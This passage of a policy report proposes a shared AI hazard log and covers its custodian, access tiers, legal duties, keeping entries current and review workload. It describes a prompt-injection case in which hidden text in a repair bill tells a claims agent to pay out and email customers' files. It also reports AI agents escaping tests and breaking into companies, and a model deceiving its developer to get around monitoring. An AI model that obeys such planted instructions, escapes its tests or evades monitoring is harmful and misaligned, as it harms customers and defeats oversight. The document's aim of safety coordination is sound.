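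Outside researchers need a way to submit reports to the log because they often find flaws that affect several companies. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) points out that many of these researchers report nothing, or tell only one developer. It proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center to send standardised flaw reports to everyone affected. The custodian of a shared log could do this with fairly little extra work, since the applicability tables would already show which members' systems to check.

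### Passing a hazard to someone else

Some hazards involve companies that do different work. Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to handle claims. One company developed the model, and another runs it on its cloud servers. A fraudster submits a repair bill containing hidden instructions to pay the claim and email other customers' files to an outside address. The log entry might read, "An agent that can make payments and send files follows instructions hidden in the documents it reads."

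Each company can provide some of the controls. The developer can train the model to ignore such instructions, the cloud host can block messages to unapproved addresses, and the insurer can have a person approve payments above £500. The log follows SMP11 in naming an owner for each control but not for the hazard itself. If the hazard had a single owner at the developer, the insurer might assume the problem was no longer its concern.

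Suppose the developer's training still fails in 3 of every 100 tests, so the developer decides that insurers should screen documents for hidden text. SMP11 covers hazards that another project is responsible for. The team that finds one must tell the person with authority in that project and record that it has done so. A developer could meet that requirement by sending an email, even if nobody reads it.

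Crossrail had a stricter rule, under which a hazard could pass to another party only with that party's recorded agreement. Under this rule, the developer would remain responsible for the screening, and the log would show the control as "proposed", until a named person at the insurer accepted it. This prevents the kind of gap that ETCS-H0022 describes, in which a train's report goes missing at a border and neither control centre is in charge of the train. The record should also state what the insurer received, such as examples of hidden text and a tool for finding it, because the insurer's acceptance makes no one safer if it lacks the means to do the screening.

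If the insurer refuses to own the control, the custodian can't force it to. The custodian can mark the control as having no owner, so every member can see that the hazard is open. The developer then has to find another control or stop offering the agent for that use.

Individual agreements would not work for a developer with 50,000 business customers, most of whom don't take part in the log. The developer could instead build the agreement into the product, so that the agent can't make payments until the customer turns on screening and names someone to approve large claims. The shared log would list the developer as responsible for that setting, and the developer would report how many customers had completed both steps.

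### What the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange

AI developers have some practice at sharing sensitive information under agreed rules. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement of March 2025 covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their experts and lawyers spent the previous year working out what the companies could exchange and which legal protections they needed, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

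The agreement's three categories of information would each fill part of a hazard log entry.

| Category | Examples | Place in a hazard log |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data | Causes, and evidence that a control failed |
| Threats | People trying to steal or manipulate a model, and their methods | Causes |
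| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons, cyberattacks, or a model acting autonomously | The capability that a hazard depends on |

The Frontier Model Forum allows companies to use the information they receive for only nine purposes, all limited to safety and security: detecting threats, developing safer models, planning for incidents, evaluating models, strengthening safeguards, safety research, writing safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in their own systems. A shared log could adopt this list almost unchanged, but some of the limits would be hard to enforce. For example, companies are allowed to use the information to generate training data that fixes a safety gap, and a competitor would struggle to tell whether the same data also made the model more capable.

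The Frontier Model Forum says the agreement works. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In May it added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

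It did not give an example of an improvement or say how often members share. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had already described the details of implementation and use as unclear, and later updates have only partly clarified them. Members may have good reasons for keeping the details private, but outsiders can't tell whether members use the channel once a year or once a day.

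The Frontier Model Forum plans to pilot sharing with frontier developers outside its membership, and promised in May to publish more about what it had learned. In June its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing that it maintains a private channel for sharing information. By September its *Publications* page listed three new briefs, on securing AI agents, testing models in several languages, and agents that use biological tools. Judging by their titles, none was an update on the agreement.

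### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's May brief separates information sharing and incident reporting from *incident response*, which means containing and recovering from an incident while it is still going on. Suppose a developer's agent gets into a medical supplier's computers. Security staff have to disconnect the agent, warn the supplier and save the records. Lawyers then work out whether the company must notify an authority. The safety team should wait until the agent is out of the supplier's network before filling in the sixteen fields of the shared log. It can do this over the following days, so that other members can check their own agents.

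The Forum warns against mixing up these activities. Reports will be unreliable if their deadline is set on the assumption that the company has already found the cause. Companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting duties.

The Forum also thinks voluntary channels are generally better than mandatory reports for near misses, because broad legal definitions could overwhelm authorities with minor cases. GovAI disagrees and recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, with independent investigations of the serious ones. It notes that several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent research, the breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements.

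The Forum's preference for narrow rules isn't surprising, because its members are the companies that would have to file those reports. It is right that definitions need care. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found still no consensus definition of an AI incident in July 2025. But a voluntary channel contains only what companies choose to report. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*), and a framework of that kind leaves the company to judge itself. A shared log would be useful whichever side wins the argument, because other developers need to hear about a near miss even if an authority already has.

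### SAFE, a proposal to pool AI incidents

In August 2026, after AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into real companies, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The week-old alliance had over 120 members, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Its draft covers security incidents in which an AI system enters another organisation's computers without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would also have to report certain near misses. A company couldn't withhold a report on the grounds that the agent meant no harm or that everyone believed the target was a simulation.

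Axios and Cybersecurity Dive between them give these deadlines.

| Deadline | What the company does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers whose data has credibly been exposed |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary report, where security and legal limits allow |
| 90 days | Reports on its repairs |

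Analysts at SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend controls. The Linux Foundation, which published the draft, says that reviews would cover the whole system around a model, including its tools, its monitoring and the people who operate it. SAFE might also publish tests and detection rules that other organisations could reuse. These would help a shared hazard log by providing evidence about which controls fail and ready-made ways to check them.

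SAFE would still deal mostly with events. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* counts nine kinds of evidence that members would have to preserve, such as prompts, tool calls and human approvals. It argues that an event without such evidence would be invisible to the institution. This is less of a problem for a hazard log, because an engineer can open an entry on a suspicion.

The draft is weakest on legal protection. SAFE offers no safe harbour (a legal rule that protects companies from penalties or lawsuits over what they disclose). TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* explains that regulators and affected parties would keep their legal rights, so an injured company's lawyers could demand the same records that a developer had preserved for SAFE. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, which helped to write the draft, told Axios that there had been "very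 little pushback" and that companies want to share. That may be true of the companies that joined, but some of the developers with most to disclose have stayed out.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not belong to the alliance in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Two of the Forum's other members are involved. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* reports that Amazon had joined and that Microsoft was contributing testing tools. In September the alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, presented SAFE as a current request for comments. SAFE therefore remains a proposal, with no record of reports or repairs to judge it by.

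### Why pilots report their own mistakes

SAFE's sponsors modelled it on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for American aviation. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using ASRS in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. An air traffic controller told Accascina to stay out of restricted airspace, but another radio call drowned out part of the message. Accascina heard a clearance to enter and clipped a corner of it. No harm resulted, but the same confusion could have killed someone on a busier day, so Accascina filed a report.

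The report went to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has that power, agreed long ago to give up some of it in exchange for the information. NASA's analysts read each report, remove the details that identify people, and send the pilot proof of filing. If the FAA later pursues the violation, a pilot who reported promptly can present that proof and usually avoid the penalty. The protection covers only inadvertent mistakes and excludes accidents and crimes. NASA then publishes the lessons in a database and a bulletin that any pilot can read. According to TinyFish, the program has received over a million reports without breaching a reporter's confidentiality.

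Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared the software that surrounds an AI agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison fits accident investigation better than it fits ASRS, which depends mainly on people choosing to write down what went wrong. Better recordings would help investigators, but they wouldn't make a company more willing to hand them over.

An AI scheme would also lack some of the conditions that help ASRS. A pilot who strays into restricted airspace has probably appeared on a controller's radar, so filing a report is an easy way to guard against a penalty. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores points out that nobody outside an AI company can observe its systems that way. The company can often stay silent without much risk. Flores also doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a summer in which AI agents escaped. Accascina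 conceded the point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. ASRS is therefore good evidence that protection encourages reports when the authorities might find out anyway, but weaker evidence that it would do so when companies can keep incidents secret.

### What makes companies hold back

A company's lawyers will probably worry most about liability. Suppose the developer of the insurance agent records in March that hidden text fools the agent in 3% of tests, and a thief uses the trick in June. The insurer's lawyers could use the entry to show that the developer had known for three months. SMP11 acknowledges that a hazard log may come up in legal proceedings and advises keeping the records accurate, complete and up to date. That is good advice for a project that has to keep a log, but a company that can choose whether to join may prefer not to have the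 entry at all.

A narrow safe harbour could remove much of this disincentive. The law would stop anyone from using a shared entry against the developer that contributed it, but lawyers could still obtain the original test results, and the developer would remain liable for the theft. Warning others would neither increase its liability nor excuse it for ignoring the hazard. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for early and candid reports, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. Until legislators act, members could promise not to use entries in lawsuits against each other, though that promise wouldn't bind an injured customer.

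Competition law also restricts what rivals may agree on. If six developers used the log to decide that none of them would release a web-browsing agent before June, a competition authority might well treat this as a cartel, even if their motive was safety. To avoid this, members should keep prices, customer lists and launch dates out of the log, and each company should decide alone whether to release a product. The custodian can collect sensitive figures and show members only the results they need. The Forum already has legal arrangements intended to keep its members within competition law, and a shared log could build on them.

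Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Keeping exact settings in local logs protects most of them, and the Forum's list of permitted uses offers some protection for the rest. Removing names is less effective than in aviation, where ASRS can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands. A log with six members can hide a company only among six, and if just two of them sell agents that handle payments, everyone can guess who reported a hazard in those agents. The log also has to name the company that runs each control so that members can ask that company about failures. The custodian should therefore hide who submitted a hazard, but accept that members will see whose systems have it.

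Some information in the log would help attackers. A working example of the hidden text that fools the insurance agent would help a developer test its own model, but it would be just as useful to a thief. The best remedy is to delay and restrict access to such details, so that the affected companies can fix the problem before many others read them.

Safe harbours and confidentiality make contributing less risky, but they give a company little reason to do it. IAPS suggests a bond-like payment that each developer would make before joining and get back in stages if it took part in good faith. A company that paid £4 million, for example, might recover £1 million a year for four years. The custodian could judge good faith by whether a member answered questions and updated its controls on time. It shouldn't go by the number of hazards a member submits, since members would then send in trivial ones.

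### Four levels of access

The table below applies these remedies to the entry about the insurance agent. The periods are suggestions that loosely follow SAFE's deadlines.

| Readers | What they see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Affected companies, the custodian and the assessor | Working examples of the hidden text and the exact settings that failed | At once |
| Named staff at all members | The condition, its causes, the controls, the company behind each control, and failure rates | The condition at once, the rest within 30 days |
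| Registered customers and researchers | The condition, and what they should change or test | As soon as there is something for them to do |
| The public | The condition and the controls that work, without company names | After 90 days, unless the custodian records a reason to wait |

The number of people who can read the log matters as much as the rules they sign. If each of six member companies let 200 employees see everything, 1,200 people could leak a working attack. If each company limited access to five named people, only 30 could.

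The custodian should warn customers such as the insurer in general terms before the details are safe to share, because they can turn on screening or lower a payment limit without seeing the attack.

Disputes will mostly concern publication, because a company can easily confuse embarrassment with danger. Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and making lessons public by default. Any exception should be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company could correct mistakes and point out specific risks, but it would not be the only judge of whether publication was safe. That rule would suit a shared log well, because an open-source developer outside the membership may be running the same kind of agent and would need to know about a hazard to fix it.

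### Whether an entry could trigger a legal duty

A confidentiality agreement can't override a legal duty to report. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The scope of this duty is uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this, and favours a reading of the Act that better serves the Act's purpose.

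California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Much of the Act concerns catastrophic risk, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) summarises as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures about 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. New York's RAISE Act sets a deadline of 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but its duties don't begin until January 2027. If passed, the federal FRONTIER Act would override the reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois, according to the commentary *congress moves at tech pace*.

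An ordinary hazard entry shouldn't trigger any of these reporting duties, because those duties apply to events and the entry describes a condition. The insurance agent's weakness isn't a serious incident until someone exploits it and causes enough harm. Adding the theft to the entry wouldn't create a duty either, since any duty would come from the theft itself. But the entry would show when the company knew about the theft, and therefore whether it reported on time.

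Near misses are harder because one kind of critical safety incident in California involves no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer that logged such behaviour as a near miss might have had to report it within 15 days. The Act also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An assessment in a developer's local log could fall under that duty even if nothing had gone wrong.

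Reporting rules could also discourage members from acting on the log's warnings. A member that reads about a competitor's incident may search its own records and find a similar one from months ago. If the reporting period starts when a company discovers an incident, finding the old one creates a duty to report it, so a cautious lawyer might advise against looking. Any safe harbour should therefore cover incidents that a company finds because of a warning in the log and promptly reports.

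Each contributor should send the first warning without waiting to check its legal duties, then check them while the custodian processes the entry. The membership agreement should state that submitting an entry never counts as reporting to an authority. The custodian should not forward entries to regulators automatically, because the log would then become the kind of scheme the Forum warns about, in which companies share only what they would tell a regulator anyway.

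### Choosing the custodian

Four kinds of organisation could plausibly run the log. Nobody has tried any of them in this role for AI, so the assessments below rest on judgement.

| Custodian | Independence | Technical competence | Legal protection | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Weak, since it depends on the companies whose hazards it records | Strong, with direct access to their specialists | Contracts on confidentiality and competition law already exist | Good while members stay |
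| Neutral foundation, such as the Linux Foundation | Better, if no group of members controls it | Strong on software security, less proven on weapons or deceptive models | Contracts only | Membership fees and grants |
| Government institute, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Independent of companies, but exposed to politics | Good, since it already tests models | Potentially strong, but only with new legislation | A public budget that may change |
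| Regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | Independent of companies | Depends on its staff | It can demand information, but may also punish the contributor | A public budget |

A regulator would be the worst choice to run a voluntary log. It could compel companies to answer, but they would be admitting weaknesses to the body that might fine them. The FAA avoided this problem by having NASA collect pilots' safety reports.

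A government institute comes closest to NASA's position because it has no product to sell and, if it lacks enforcement powers, cannot impose penalties. But companies in one country may not want to disclose their weaknesses to another country's government, and freedom of information laws might expose entries unless legislators wrote an exemption. The institute could also be short of money. According to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, some of the people planning the industry's new standards body doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests of frontier models.

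That planned body is another candidate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies want to model it on the American self-regulator for brokers and investment firms, which would probably give it more authority over its members than the Forum has. That authority might make members less frank, for the same reason that pilots don't report to the FAA. 李 adds that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside its first assessments, though a shared log needs them. The Information reports that the three companies intend to proceed without government oversight.

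A neutral foundation could more easily admit cloud hosts, customers and open-source developers. The Linux Foundation recommends that SAFE have independent governance, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls its findings. Accascina objects that the draft gives governments only observer status and gives international public institutions no role. Adding legitimacy later can be slow. Accascina cites ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and addresses, which took nearly twenty years to leave American government supervision. But a more representative log would contain very little if the main frontier developers did not take part.

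The most practical start would be to have an industry body run the log, with a government institute as independent assessor. The Forum already has the members, the contracts and a private channel, and could begin without waiting for legislation. The assessor would read every entry and every rejected submission, and publish its opinion of how well the custodian was running the log, without naming companies. The ETCS log works in a broadly similar way, with suppliers writing the entries and a public agency reviewing them. This would work only if the assessor had a written guarantee that it need not pass individual entries to regulators, which would require a change in the law in some countries.

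Funding is unlikely to be the main problem. Six staff at £150,000 each would cost £900,000 a year, or £150,000 for each of six members. The fee structure matters more than the amount. If fees rose with the number of entries, companies would save money by reporting fewer hazards, and if members paid month by month, one large member could threaten to leave whenever it disliked a decision. Equal fees, paid three years in advance, would make both problems less likely.

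The choice of custodian need not be permanent. SMP11 allows a hazard log to pass from one organisation to another as a project develops, for example from the contractor that builds a ship to the ministry that operates it. The members' contract should also allow for a transfer, by requiring the custodian to keep a complete copy of the log, including its journal, with a second organisation. If legislators later protect contributors, a government institute could take over the existing records and hazard numbers.

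## Keeping entries current

Entries in the log start to go out of date as soon as someone changes a system. An entry is *stale* when it no longer accurately describes the system, the hazard or the controls. A stale entry can be worse than a missing one, because a safety team has little reason to retest a control that the log lists as working.

### How an entry goes stale

Suppose the log contains the entry "An agent with access to confidential code can send data outside the company without anyone stopping it." In March, a developer recorded a network block as the control, named an engineer as its owner, and attached a test in which all 500 of the agent's attempts to send data out failed. By September, the entry could be wrong in five ways, even though nobody has edited it.

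| What changes | What happens between March and September | Out-of-date detail in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The agent gains a tool for sending email | Tools: command line only |
| The control | The network team exempts a website so that software updates can download | Every unapproved site is blocked |
| The threat | Criminals start hiding instructions in free software that the agent installs | Cause: the agent's own mistakes |
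| The owner | The engineer leaves the company | The engineer's name |
| The evidence | A new model replaces the one in the test | 500 failed attempts |

The people who make these changes may not know that the log exists. The network team probably saw the exemption as routine maintenance. The change in the threat happened outside the company.

Old evidence is the easiest of these to overlook, because the test was sound and its result is still true of the March model. That model's 500 failures in a row suggest that it would succeed in fewer than about 0.6% of similar attempts, using a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of attempts). The failures don't establish a limit for the September model, which may be better at finding gaps. In a shared log the problem also spreads, because other members may have copied the network block based on that result.

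### Events that should prompt an update

SMP11 from ASEMS Online lists the events after which a project should update its hazard log. Each has a fairly clear equivalent at an AI developer.

| Event in SMP11 | Equivalent for an AI developer | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Formal analysis identifies a hazard or possible accident | An evaluation shows that a model can now find security flaws unaided | Whether to open an entry, and which old entries assumed the model couldn't do this |
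| The design changes | A new model, more training, or a new tool | The applicability table and all evidence from the old version |
| A procedure changes | Staff start approving an agent's actions in batches | Whether the approval still works as a control |
| The operating environment changes | A hospital starts using a model built for offices | The setting, the people at risk and the severity |
| An incident occurs, perhaps during testing | An agent reaches an outside system during an evaluation | Whether the hazard was in the log and why its controls failed |
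| More information emerges about a known hazard | Another member reports a much higher failure rate | The likelihood and how each member measured it |
| Someone issues or reissues a safety document | A new system card or safety framework | References to old documents and capability thresholds |

A weakened safeguard could count as either a design change or a procedure change, and it should lead to a new risk rating as well as a new description. According to James, Crossrail contractors had to review the ratings for the remaining risk whenever they added or rejected an action to control a risk. If an AI developer makes a filter less strict because customers complain about refusals, it should likewise review the ratings for the remaining risk from every hazard linked to that filter.

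Rail guidance adds a reason to update an entry that SMP11 covers only indirectly. *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024), from Britain's Office of Rail and Road, the rail regulator, calls for an update when assumptions about the system change. Abbott Risk Consulting's *international Engineering Safety Management Good Practice Handbook Volume 2* (2022) gives the example of an electric train whose designers assume that the supply voltage will stay within certain limits. Someone has to confirm this when the train enters service, and it has to remain true for the rest of the train's life. An AI developer might similarly assume that a doctor reads every discharge note its model writes. The hospital could drop that check without telling anyone, and nothing the developer did would prompt an update.

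The handbook suggests keeping a register of assumptions with the hazard log and making someone responsible for each one. In a shared log, each entry could list its assumptions, and the developer could ask its customers once or twice a year whether those assumptions still hold.

People will forget to report many of these events, especially on the day of a release, so members should connect their local logs to systems they already use. When a developer releases a model, its release software could list every entry that covers the previous version. When an employee's account closes, the staff directory could mark that person's controls as having no owner. These connections will not detect new tricks criminals invent, so somebody still has to watch for those.

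### Review by event and review by calendar

SMP11 also calls for reviews at regular intervals, whether or not anything has happened. A review that follows an event can start the same day, but only if someone recognises the event and reports it. A scheduled review can catch changes that nobody reported, but it is slower. With reviews every 90 days, such a change goes unnoticed for 45 days on average, and a developer that releases a model every month could release three before the next review. A two-year cycle, like the longest in the ETCS log's revision history, would be far too slow.

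Calendar reviews are also dull, and a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in forty entries may not read the forty-first carefully. Members should therefore rely on reviews triggered by events for changes they make themselves, such as new models and tools, and use calendar reviews for new threats, forgotten assumptions and changes that someone failed to report.

NASA left many old safety decisions about the space shuttle unreviewed. It granted a waiver when it could not redesign or replace a critical component. In 2003, after the loss of the shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA had not reviewed more than 36% of those waivers in ten years. The board took this as a sign that NASA was not aggressively monitoring changes in risk.

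The board blamed the Columbia accident on insulating foam that hit the wing during launch, not on an overdue waiver. NASA had grown used to foam strikes because earlier shuttles had survived them. But a waiver is still a decision to accept a risk, much like the ones AI developers would record in their local logs. Each of those decisions should have an end date, after which the person accountable has to make it again or withdraw the system.

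### Why an edit should not count as a review

A log can also make a neglected entry look recently reviewed. Crossrail's hazard database had a field called "Last Review Date", but according to James, it automatically showed when someone last updated the record. If an engineer examined a hazard in January 2014 and a colleague corrected a spelling mistake in June 2016, the field would show June 2016, even though nobody had examined the hazard for over two years.

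The field could also hide a careful review, because an engineer who spent a day checking a record and found nothing to change would leave the old date in place. There is no evidence that this harmed anyone on Crossrail, and the safety team may have tracked its reviews elsewhere. The problem would matter more in a log shared by competitors, who can't easily ask each other what a date means.

A shared log should keep three separate dates.

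| Date | Who or what sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Last edited | The software, after any change | 2 November, when someone corrected a spelling |
| Last reviewed | A named person who has checked the entry against the current system, even if it needed no changes | 10 August |
| Evidence gathered | The tester, with the model version and settings | 3 March, on a model that the developer has since replaced |

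All three dates together let a reader of this entry see that the evidence is eight months old and concerns another model. With only the automatic date, 2 November, the reader would assume that the entry was up to date. An entry with several controls will have several evidence dates, and the custodian should display the oldest one that the entry still relies on.

Members also have to agree on what each date means and announce any change. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that its AI models have found in other organisations' software. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that until late August each finding had a date labelled "Reported to tracker". The label is now "Discovered or logged", and the date can be earlier. Anyone who calculated repair times from both versions would get inconsistent results, but could find out why from the note.

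### The arithmetic of upkeep

Accurate dates are little use if nobody has time for the reviews. If the shared log had 400 entries and the custodian reviewed each one every 90 days, it would do about 1,620 reviews a year. At three hours each, including questions to the members, the reviews would take about 4,870 hours, or roughly three full-time staff. If the custodian had a staff of six, that would leave only half of them to admit new hazards, answer email and do all other work.

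New models create far more work. If six developers each release a model every month, that makes 72 models a year. Checking each one against all 400 entries would take 28,800 checks. At three hours per check, the work would occupy about 50 people full time. At ten minutes per check, it would still take 4,800 hours, and ten minutes is barely enough time to read an entry and too little to test a control.

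These figures are illustrative, but no plausible change to them would make it practical to check everything. The log would fall behind if even a few more reviews came due each month than staff could complete.

### How the National Vulnerability Database fell behind

This has already happened to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a much better-funded register. The NVD takes each software flaw with a CVE number and adds what security teams need to act on it, including a severity score and a list of affected products and versions. The database, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had a budget of roughly $7.6 million in 2023.

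The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) describes how the database's backlog grew. In February 2024 the contract for the database's analysts lapsed, and their work almost stopped. NIST had known since July 2022 that it would need a new contractor. In May 2024 it promised to clear the backlog by the end of September, which meant processing about 6,200 flaws a month, though it had never managed more than 5,000. The analysts fell behind by an average of only about 740 flaws a month, but that was enough to double the backlog from about 13,000 in June 2024 to over 27,000 by the end of 2025.

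Analysts spent most of their time working out which product versions each flaw affected, and another government agency stopped doing this work partly because it took so long. The custodian of a shared AI hazard log would face the same task in every applicability table, so members should fill in the rows for their own systems.

NIST put the most dangerous flaws first, including those that attackers were already using, but it set no deadline for them. The inspectors judged one weekday a reasonable deadline and found that NIST had missed it for 34% of the 226 flaws they checked. For at least four months in 2025, the database's public dashboard showed wrong figures for two status fields, so users couldn't tell how large the backlog was. Three-quarters of the security professionals who answered a survey said they now relied on the database less, but all the respondents had signed an open letter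 criticising NIST, so they may not be typical users.

NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry. In 2025 it gave about 20,000 entries the status "Deferred", according to the blogger jericho (2026). In April 2026 Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). NIST (2026) announced that it would still list every flaw but would analyse only those most likely to have widespread effects. It moved the pre-March backlog into a "Not Scheduled" category. Analysts had processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had risen by 263% since 2020.

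NIST also used to reanalyse an entry whenever someone modified it. Now it does so only if it knows of a change that materially affects its analysis. This saves a lot of work, but NIST can miss an important change if nobody reports it.

"Not Scheduled" is much better than a promise NIST couldn't keep, because users can tell that no analyst has looked at the flaw, but they still have to do the analysis themselves. The custodian of a shared log could reasonably use such a label for minor hazards, but not for one that might kill thousands of people. The admission test should keep many hazards out of a shared log, whereas the NVD has to list every flaw that gets a number.

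### More flaws found than fixed

The number of reported software flaws has since grown. In May 2026, the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General projected that the year's total would pass 60,000. It had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026).

AI can find flaws much faster than people can deal with them. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April, Anthropic gives selected organisations a powerful model to search important software for flaws. It also reports some of its own findings to the maintainers who look after open-source code. On 22 May, Anthropic's ledger listed 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers, who had fixed 97 of them to Anthropic's knowledge, according to a mailing-list message published by Openwall (2026). By November, the ledger listed 5,087 reports and 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing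 Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Reports had more than tripled, while the share known to be fixed had fallen from about 6% to 4%.

VulnCheck, a security company, makes the gap look larger by comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings in the ledger. Most of those are candidates that Anthropic has not yet reported, so maintainers have had no chance to fix them. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a reading that Anthropic's figures don't support. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Some open-source maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, in which case the ledger is out of date.

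Even on the fairer comparison, over 4,800 reported flaws had no known fix. In November Anthropic lowered three of the ledger's totals after finding that many reported flaws duplicated its other findings. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates in the ledger, nearly eight times the number of fixes. If members of a shared hazard log let AI tools submit hazards freely, the custodian could easily spend its time on duplicates and leave the controls for known hazards unchecked.

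### Tiers, expiry dates and a cap

The custodian can reduce the work by reviewing the most serious hazards most often. The 400 entries might divide as follows.

| Tier | Entries | Calendar review | Reviews a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards in the top two severity bands, and any hazard with a broken control | 60 | Every 90 days | 243 |
| Other hazards whose controls depend on how a model behaves | 140 | Every six months | 280 |
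| The rest | 200 | Once a year | 200 |
| Total | 400 | | 723 |

At three hours each, these reviews would take about 2,170 hours, the work of a little over one full-time employee instead of three. Any entry would still get an immediate review after a relevant event. The top tier also needs a deadline, such as five working days after an event, because NIST's experience suggests that a priority without one may have little effect.

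Tiers do little to reduce the 28,800 checks on new models, so evidence from those checks should expire automatically. Each test result would list the model version and settings it applies to. When the developer releases a new version, the software would change the control's state from "working" to "unconfirmed" until someone tests it again. The state should not change to "broken", because the control may well still work.

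Some evidence that a safeguard works can safely carry over to a new model. A network block works outside the model, so a new model does not change the block's settings, although a more capable one may find a way round it. Refusal training is part of the model, so evidence that it works should always expire when the model changes. Because every developer would otherwise be tempted to carry over everything, a developer that wants to keep old evidence should give a reason and name the person who decided, and other members should be able to see both.

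Suppose that for each new model, 250 of the 400 entries either don't apply to the developer's products or have evidence that can carry over. If automated tests cover another 100, people have to check only 50. Across 72 models, that makes 3,600 checks a year instead of 28,800. If each check takes half an hour, every developer would spend about 25 hours a month on them, which seems manageable for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

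A cap on entries would keep the log small enough for its staff to review. Under the tiers above, each entry needs about 5.4 hours of review a year on average. Two reviewers with 3,450 hours between them could review about 640 entries, so members might set the cap at 600. Once the log reached the cap, they would have to merge duplicates, pay for another reviewer, or move some minor entries to a visible list marked "not under review".

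Because a cap could keep out a serious hazard, it should limit how many entries the custodian promises to keep current, not how many hazards members can report. Members may also be tempted to close entries early to make room, so the custodian should not accept a full log as a reason for closure.

### How much of the upkeep AI could do

AI tools could take over much of the routine work. A model could compare each entry with a developer's release notes, flag references to old versions, run standard tests on a new model, remind control owners about overdue answers and draft corrections. NIST is considering something similar and asked in August 2026 for advice on using AI to fix the NVD, with replies due by 13 October, according to *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (todb, 2026).

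AI is less likely to make difficult judgements more consistent. At the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, pairs of cybersecurity specialists separately rated the severity of 69 software flaws. The two specialists gave the same detailed rating for only eight of them. The office also tried an AI model, and its ratings were about as inconsistent. NIST replied that its own analysts have months of training and double-check every score, so they may do better than the office's specialists did. But using AI to rate hazards in a shared log would probably lower the cost without making the ratings more reliable.

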